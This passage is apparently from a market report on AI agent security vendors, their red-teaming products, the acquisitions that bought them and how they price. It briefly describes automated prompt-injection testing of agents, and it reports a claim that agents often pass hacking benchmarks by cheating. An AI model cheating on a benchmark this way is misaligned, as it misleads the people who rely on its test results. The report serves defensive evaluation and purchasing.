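Few companies have staff who can run an adaptive attack, and several startups sell software that runs one. SPLX (formerly SplxAI) simulates attackers against a customer's agent, using a growing database of attack methods. SiliconANGLE's *SplxAI gets $7M to block prompt injection attacks on AI agents* (2025) reports that SPLX also analyses logs for attacks in progress, and that its customers included KPMG and the AI search company Glean. SPLX said that testing by hand costs at least five times as much. Its free tool Agentic Radar reads an agent's code and maps how the agent's parts and tools connect, which is a good starting point for the list of harmful outcomes.

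Promptfoo, now owned by OpenAI, makes an open-source tool that lets developers write tests in a file and rerun them after each change. Dreadnode is closer to a research lab for AI hacking, and builds tools for evaluating both what AI systems can attack and how they can be attacked. CrowdStrike cites Dreadnode's work on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as evidence that agents often pass benchmarks by cheating. Somebody should therefore read a sample of the transcripts from any automated test, including those from successful runs.

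Straiker sells a testing product, Ascend AI, alongside its detector. According to Straiker's *Agentic AI Security for Every Agent*, Ascend tests for prompt injection, misuse of tools and manipulation between agents. Straiker advertises that each attack its researchers find becomes both an Ascend test and a detection rule. This helps customers find and fix problems, but it also means the detector probably already has rules for the attacks Ascend tries, so a customer who uses the detector should have someone other than Straiker test it.

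Who pays for a test also matters. In October 2026, Straiker announced that it would supply "independent" testing for Workday's Agent Passport, which gives Workday customers evidence about an agent before they install it. Workday's venture arm had invested in Straiker in June, as Dina reported, though Straiker may well be independent of the companies that make the agents.

Automated testing is good for frequent checks, and AutoDojo suggests that it needn't be expensive. It found nearly as many successful attacks on PIGuard with a cheap attacking model (26.2%) as with a leading one (28.0%). It is still worth paying human testers before an agent gets control of money, since human contestants beat every defence that Nasr and colleagues gave them to attack.

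### Independent comparisons of products

Nobody appears to have published an independent, adaptive comparison of the main commercial products. The closest thing is a project by the testing laboratory SecureIQLab. Its *Independent validation. The layer your stack is missing* describes 24 attack scenarios and eight that measure false alarms. The laboratory's test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), covers direct and indirect injection. Content Engine's *SecureIQLab SOCx Platform Adds AI Security Validation Across Four Methodologies* says that vendors did not commission the comparison and that it would consider up to 20 of them. It also says that SecureIQLab aimed to have results before the Black Hat conference in summer 2026. Results for named products don't seem to be public yet.

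Even when they are, they may not cover what the invoice agent's owner needs to know. SecureIQLab tests what goes into a model, what comes out and what the model retrieves from documents. A payment made with a tool doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories.

SecureIQLab has also tested single products for their makers. F5 says its AI Guardrails blocked 19,356 of the 19,679 attacks in SecureIQLab's test, or 98.36%. The laboratory is independent, but F5 hired it and publishes the result as marketing. The attacks covered ten categories, including toxic output, so the total doesn't measure protection against prompt injection alone. It also can't be ranked against Straiker's 98.1% or the 98% that Check Point claims for Lakera, because each figure comes from a different set of attacks.

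Other comparisons don't measure protection. Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* (2026) lists prices, licences and owners for 23 products, taken from the vendors' sites, and says it does not rank them by test score. Straiker's *Top 7 AI runtime security platforms* puts Straiker first. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* runs attacks, but it compares models rather than the products that protect them.

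A buyer with two products on a shortlist can make a better comparison than any of these by testing both on identical copies of the agent, with the same ordinary tasks and the same number of attack attempts. The attacker should develop attacks separately for each product, because replaying those developed against the first would give the second an unfair advantage. A third run, with neither product and only a register check in the company's own code, would show what the subscription adds.

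## Acquisitions and which products can stay independent

A company that buys one of these products may find that its supplier has a new owner before the contract ends. Zenity, for example, agreed to sell itself to F5 four months after its last funding round. In 2025, large security companies bought several of the best-known makers of injection detectors. In 2026, they also bought startups that manage agents' identities, test agents or control what agents do.

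The table lists the main deals. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* gives the figures for Robust Intelligence and Protect AI, NAND Research's *CrowdStrike's Shopping Spree, Acquires SGNL and Seraphic* gives the one for SGNL, and Curry's *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (2026) gives the one for Koi. "Official" means the buyer published the price, and a dash means the table gives no price.

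| Announced | Buyer | Startup | Main product | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Model testing | $500 million | Estimate |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning, detectors | $650 million | Reported |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Control of employees' AI use | $180 million | Official |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Filters and testing | $180 million | Official |
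| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Injection detector | $190 million | Official |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Prompt filtering | $223 million | Official |
| January 2026 | CrowdStrike | SGNL | Continuous access checks | $740 million | Reported |
| February 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Finding agents and their access | At most $65 million | Estimate |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Testing tool | Undisclosed | — |
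| Early 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Checks on AI tools on employees' computers | $400 million | Reported |
| May 2026 | Akamai | LayerX | Control of AI use in browsers | $205 million | Official |
| July 2026 | Cyera | Oasis | Agent and machine identity | $1 billion | Reported |
| July 2026 | Okta | Permiso | Agent and machine identity | — | — |
| August 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | Testing and protection of running agents | — | — |
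| By October 2026 | Cisco | Astrix | Agent and machine identity | — | — |
| By October 2026 | 1Password | Apono | Access management | — | — |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler and Dreadnode | Monitoring and filtering; simulated attacks | $495 million | Reported |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Monitoring and control of agents | $700 million | Official |

The Wall Street Journal reported that CrowdStrike would pay $495 million for Fiddler and Dreadnode together. About four-fifths of that is for Fiddler, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. Check Point bought Cyata and two other Israeli startups for an estimated $150 million in total, according to the newspaper Calcalist, cited in SecurityWeek. The estimate includes $85 million for one of the other two, which would leave at most $65 million for Cyata.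 Akamai's price for LayerX comes from Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*.

### Why press estimates run high

The estimates for these deals are higher than the official prices wherever both are available. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) repeated a press estimate of $250 million to $300 million. A month later, SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, gave a price of about $180 million in cash and shares. Forrester put Lakera at about $300 million, but Check Point (2026) reported paying about $190 million in net cash. Forrester put Pangea at $260 million, while CrowdStrike's annual report gives $212.1 million in net cash and $10.6 million in replacement awards for Pangea's staff.

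The figures differ partly because they count different things. A net cash price excludes the startup's own cash, which the buyer gets with the company. CrowdStrike also excluded the value of awards that Pangea's employees earn only by staying. A founder or investor who tells a journalist what a deal is worth may well include both.

The same thing seems to have happened with Zenity. F5 announced a price of about $700 million, while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reported $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) explains that the official price assumes a company with no cash or debt, and that F5 will add shares to keep employees. Zenity probably still has much of the money it raised in August, so payment for that cash and the extra shares could account for most of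 the gap. But Globes also reports that each founder owns 10% and will receive about $100 million in cash, although 10% of $750 million is $75 million, so the official figure is safer for comparisons.

In these four deals, the official price was 14% to 40% below the estimate. The table's prices for Robust Intelligence and Protect AI may be too high by a similar margin.

### Price and money raised

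Lakera had raised $30 million by July 2024, Goldman reported. It sold for ten times that amount if the widely quoted price of $300 million is right, or a little over six times at the official price.

The table makes the same comparison for the other startups for which both figures are available. The funding totals come from F5 for CalypsoAI, from Ynetnews' *Oasis Security raises $120M Series B to secure rise of enterprise AI* for Oasis, and from SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026) for Zenity. SiliconANGLE's report on Prompt Security says only that the estimated price was more than ten times the money raised, so the startup must have raised less than $30 million.

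| Startup | Money raised | Price | Price divided by money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | $30 million | $190 million | 6.3 |
| Prompt Security | Under $30 million | $180 million | Over 6 |
| CalypsoAI | Over $40 million | $180 million | Under 4.5 |
| Oasis | $195 million | $1 billion | 5.1 |
| Zenity | $185 million | $700 million | 3.8 |

Zenity has the lowest multiple despite the second-highest price, partly because it raised $125 million four months before the sale. It had raised only $60 million until then.

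An investor's return differs from these multiples because it depends on when the investor bought shares. Zenity's first investors valued it at $15 million in 2021. The sale price given by Globes is 60 times that, but the newspaper expects the venture fund Vertex to make only 20 to 30 times its investment, because each later round created new shares and reduced Vertex's percentage. At the official price, investors who joined in August at a valuation of $500 million would get back about 1.4 times their money after four months.

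Lists like these leave out the failures. A startup that closes has no sale price, and one that raised $40 million and sold for $25 million has little reason to publicize it. Suppose ten startups each raise $30 million, three of them sell for $190 million each, and the other seven return nothing. Each of the three sells for 6.3 times what it raised, but investors in the whole group get back $570 million on $300 million, or 1.9 times their money. Nobody has published the real proportion for agent security. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counted 37 cybersecurity deals in October 2026 alone, so the table above is a small sample that favors successes.

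### Why large companies buy instead of building

Forrester thinks the acquirers wanted experts, new products and a first set of large customers, and most of all wanted to avoid being the only major vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. Curry similarly argues that OpenAI could afford to hire nearly anyone but could get a testing tool faster by buying Promptfoo.

Little of the price of an acquisition may be for existing software. In its accounts, CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, about 6% of the purchase price. It recorded nearly all the rest as goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays beyond the assets it can value separately. CrowdStrike attributes that goodwill mainly to Pangea's employees, growth in new markets and the benefits of combining the two companies.

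Accounting rules don't let a buyer list a team of engineers as a separate asset, so their value goes into goodwill. The small share of Pangea's price assigned to technology therefore doesn't mean that its software was poor. Technology made up between 8% and 14% of the price for three other startups that CrowdStrike bought in 2024 and 2025, none of which specialized in AI security. Pangea's share is the lowest of the four, which fits a young company that CrowdStrike bought for its people and its head start.

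The buyers in the earlier deals weren't after revenue. CrowdStrike reported that Pangea had no material effect on its results, and Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition* reports that F5 expected the same of CalypsoAI. Zenity is a bigger business, and Deutscher reports that F5 expects it to add $20 million to revenue in the current financial year. F5's year ends in September and the deal should close by April, so the $20 million probably covers about six months. On that basis, F5 is paying roughly 17 times Zenity's annual revenue. It is borrowing up to $500 million for the purchase, has cut its forecast for adjusted earnings per share by 4.1%, and doesn't expect its profit margin to grow again until the 2029 financial year.

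A large vendor can justify such prices because it already has the customers. Check Point protects more than 100,000 organizations. If one in fifty paid an extra $10,000 a year for Lakera's detector, that would bring in $20 million a year, and Check Point's existing sales staff could sell it. Lakera would have had to find and persuade those 2,000 customers itself. The purchase was also small for Check Point, which spent seven times as much buying back its own shares in 2025.

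Founders have their own reasons to sell. Forrester mentions tight security budgets, an uncertain economy, and national rules that favour local suppliers and are hard for a small company to meet in every country.

### What bundling does to a startup

Bundling means selling several products together, usually at a discount. CrowdStrike's fees depend on which products a customer buys and how many endpoints (computers, servers and other devices) it protects. Subscriptions typically last one to three years, and customers generally can't cancel early. At renewal, the vendor can add agent security to the contract.

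Suppose a company pays its main security supplier $500,000 a year, and the supplier offers agent protection for another $30,000. A startup asks $100,000 for something better. The customer has to decide whether the improvement is worth an extra $70,000, and there are almost no independent tests to help it decide. A new supplier also means another security review, another contract and another screen for the security team to watch. If the startup cuts its price to $40,000, it needs two and a half times as many customers to earn the same revenue.

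Bundling pushes down a startup's sale price by making it harder to stay independent, which leaves the founders with less power to refuse an offer. But it can also push the price up, because a buyer that can add the product to thousands of contracts may be willing to pay far more than the startup could ever be worth alone. The founders get a good share of that extra value only if several buyers want the company. CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion, which will combine two potential bidders into one.

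Large vendors have so far kept buying after their first acquisition, so a startup can still find a buyer if it solves a problem the first purchase left open. F5 bought CalypsoAI and launched its own AI security platform, but still agreed to buy Zenity 15 months after the CalypsoAI deal. CrowdStrike bought Pangea, SGNL, Fiddler and Dreadnode in little more than a year.

A bundled product may also be unfinished. Forrester warns that integrating an acquired product takes time, though it expects these small cloud-based companies to be easier to absorb than most. It advises customers to ask the vendor which features work now, which are still planned, and whether they will cost extra.

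### How startups charge

A startup can charge for each check it makes, each agent, or each employee or computer, or it can charge a fixed annual fee. The choice affects how customers use the product as well as what they pay.

The invoice agent makes about 480 tool calls a day, or 120,000 in a year of 250 working days. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand checks, protecting it would cost $120 a year, even though the agent may pay out millions of pounds. A startup that charges per check earns substantial revenue only from very busy agents, and its customers can save money by checking fewer calls.

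Charging per agent requires an accurate count, which many companies don't have. It also encourages them to combine several jobs in one agent with broad permissions, which violates the principle of least privilege. Charging per employee is easier to budget, but a clerk may use one agent while a programmer may start fifty. A fixed annual fee avoids these problems but is the easiest price for a larger vendor to undercut.

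Free and built-in tools, such as Anthropic's probes, Meta's Prompt Guard and Cisco's Quarry, put further pressure on prices. OpenAI plans to merge Promptfoo's platform into Frontier, its product for building and managing agents. Startups also offer free tools, as Capsule does with ClawGuard, presumably to find customers for its paid product.

Somebody still has to install a free detector or testing tool, update it and read its results, and a startup can charge for that work. But free tools make it hard to charge much for detection itself. They compete less with a product that connects a payment rule to a company's supplier register.

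### The $3 million bar

A startup that wants to stay independent usually has to raise more money after its seed round. The old rule of thumb was about $1 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, before a Series A. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million, according to Zorz.

A startup can meet DataTribe's standard of $3 million a year with 30 customers paying $100,000 each or 75 paying $40,000. If it charged a dollar per thousand checks, it would need to sell three billion checks a year. Geordie AI had about 30 customers when it raised its Series A in May 2026, so they would have had to pay an average of about $100,000 for it to meet the standard.

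The estimate describes strong rounds across the whole startup market, so it isn't a minimum for agent security, where eager investors may accept less. The median American Series A rose from $13.7 million in 2025 to $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026. But the number of these rounds has barely changed since early 2025, while more startups have been raising seed money, so competition for each round has increased.

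A founder with $800,000 in revenue and a year of cash left may therefore prefer an offer from Check Point to raising another round. This is probably one reason so many young companies appear in the table of deals, although founders rarely say so when they announce a sale.

Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, is more optimistic about fundraising. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, he cited a count of 62 cybersecurity seed and Series A rounds in the third quarter of 2026, totaling $1.16 billion. He advises founders to show investors a buyer with a budget and a measurable result, such as smaller losses. That is good advice but hard to follow in this market, because hardly anyone knows how much money companies lose to prompt injection.

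### Care's comparison with fraud detection

Care expects some kinds of AI security product to stay independent and others to become features of larger products. He bases this on the market for fraud detection, which he helped to define as an analyst at Gartner. At first, no single department was responsible for fraud, which fell between payments, risk and IT. Vendors sold separate tools for tasks such as recognizing a customer's device, applying fixed rules or spotting unusual behaviour. According to Care, this became a proper market only when buyers saw that they had to combine the signals from these tools and decide on each transaction as it happened.

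He thinks agent security is now at the stage of separate tools. He expects the product that lasts to be one that decides, while an agent is working, what it may do and on whose behalf. He says standalone injection detection is "on borrowed time" and will become part of gateways and the model makers' own protections. He expects the same for tools that scan models for hidden flaws or list the components of an AI system, and for most tools that check how AI systems are configured.

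For the invoice agent, a decision product could combine the clerk's identity, the supplier register, the age of the bank account, the amount and a detector's score for the email before a payment goes out. An unregistered account would be enough to block the payment, while a suspicious email might only send the payment to a clerk for approval. The detector would still be useful, but few customers would buy it separately.

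The comparison is imperfect because a bank eventually learns about many fraudulent payments from customer complaints and can use those cases to improve its decisions, while a company whose agent leaked a customer list may never find out. Payments are also much more alike across banks than agents' tasks are across companies. A payment fraud vendor can therefore reuse much of what it learns about normal payments at one customer, but an agent security vendor may have to start nearly from scratch with each new kind of agent.

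### Testing the forecast against the deals

The prices seem at first to support Care. Prompt Security, CalypsoAI, Lakera and Pangea, which mainly monitored or filtered model inputs and outputs, sold for $180 million to $223 million each in August and September 2025. SGNL, Oasis and Zenity, which focus more on controlling what software is allowed to access or do, sold for $700 million to $1 billion each in 2026.

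But the three later companies sold in a different year, and at least two of them had raised much more money. Relative to the money it had raised, Lakera sold for more than either Oasis or Zenity. A high price shows that a buyer wanted a company badly, but the company's product may still be unable to survive on its own. Palo Alto Networks reportedly paid $650 million for Protect AI, more than three times Lakera's price, although Protect AI scans models, which is one of the jobs Care expects to become a feature.

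The kinds of products that companies combined are better evidence. Fiddler's models filter malicious prompts, which the company says adds less than 80 milliseconds of delay. A business with an injection filter could therefore still sell for about $400 million in November 2026, but Fiddler also tests agents before launch and traces their reasoning after a mistake. *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* (Kerravala, 2026) likewise argues that filtering prompts is not enough, and that companies need to test and monitor agents and reassess them whenever their tools or permissions change. Both deals fit Care's claim about *standalone* detection quite well.

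The other half of Care's forecast is about which products will last, and the companies that make them may still be acquired. Zenity checks each action an agent takes, which is close to what Care expects to last, and it is about to become part of F5. Care also cites the purchases of Astrix, Apono and Cyata as consolidation, and products like theirs supply information about whom an agent is acting for. Customers may well keep paying separately for products that make decisions about agents, but buy them from large security companies.

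### The case for independence

Founders often argue, as Geordie's chief executive does, that customers need a neutral supplier. This is a good reason not to rely on a model maker's tools alone, but a weaker reason to prefer a startup to F5 or CrowdStrike, which don't sell leading models either. A startup's neutrality towards other security products matters more. An acquirer has an incentive to make the startup's product work best with its own firewall or monitoring software, and customers who use a competitor's may get new features later than others.

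Specialists can also know one problem much better than a general supplier does. Otto reports that Zenity has more than 30 threat researchers and helps lead OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents. This expertise helps a startup win customers, but large companies also want to buy it, so it delays an acquisition more than it prevents one. A startup that knows accounting systems in detail, and can maintain payment rules across all of them, might be less attractive to a firewall company and easier to keep independent, but it would probably grow more slowly.

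Startups have their best opening with agents that work across several platforms. An agent may start in Copilot Studio, read a file in another company's cloud and call a tool on an employee's laptop. No platform's owner has much reason to build good controls for its competitors' platforms, but a startup can connect to all of them. The startup still depends on the access each owner allows, and Microsoft or Salesforce could weaken an independent product just by changing a hook it relies on.

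Large vendors are buying testing companies, although testing should be the easiest product to keep independent. Customers have an obvious reason to want a tester that sells neither the model nor the defence. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode, and Fortinet has agreed to buy Virtue AI. Each buyer has something to gain from good test results. Customers would apparently like independent tests but haven't paid enough for them to outweigh what a large vendor could offer these companies.

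A startup can also stay independent by becoming large enough to buy others. Fortune (2026) reported that Cyera, the private company that bought Oasis, raised $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion, up from $6 billion six months earlier. Its chief executive, Yotam Segev, said the business "had legs before AI". Cyera protects all kinds of company data, so unlike a startup that sells only a detector, it doesn't depend on customers continuing to worry about prompt injection.

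A customer can prepare for the sale of its vendor by asking for a short contract, a fixed renewal price and the right to leave if a new owner drops support for a model or platform the customer uses. It should also keep its payment rules, the connection to its supplier register and its collection of successful test attacks in its own systems. The invoice agent's most important protection would then keep working when the vendor was sold, and the customer could run the same attacks against any replacement the new owner offered.
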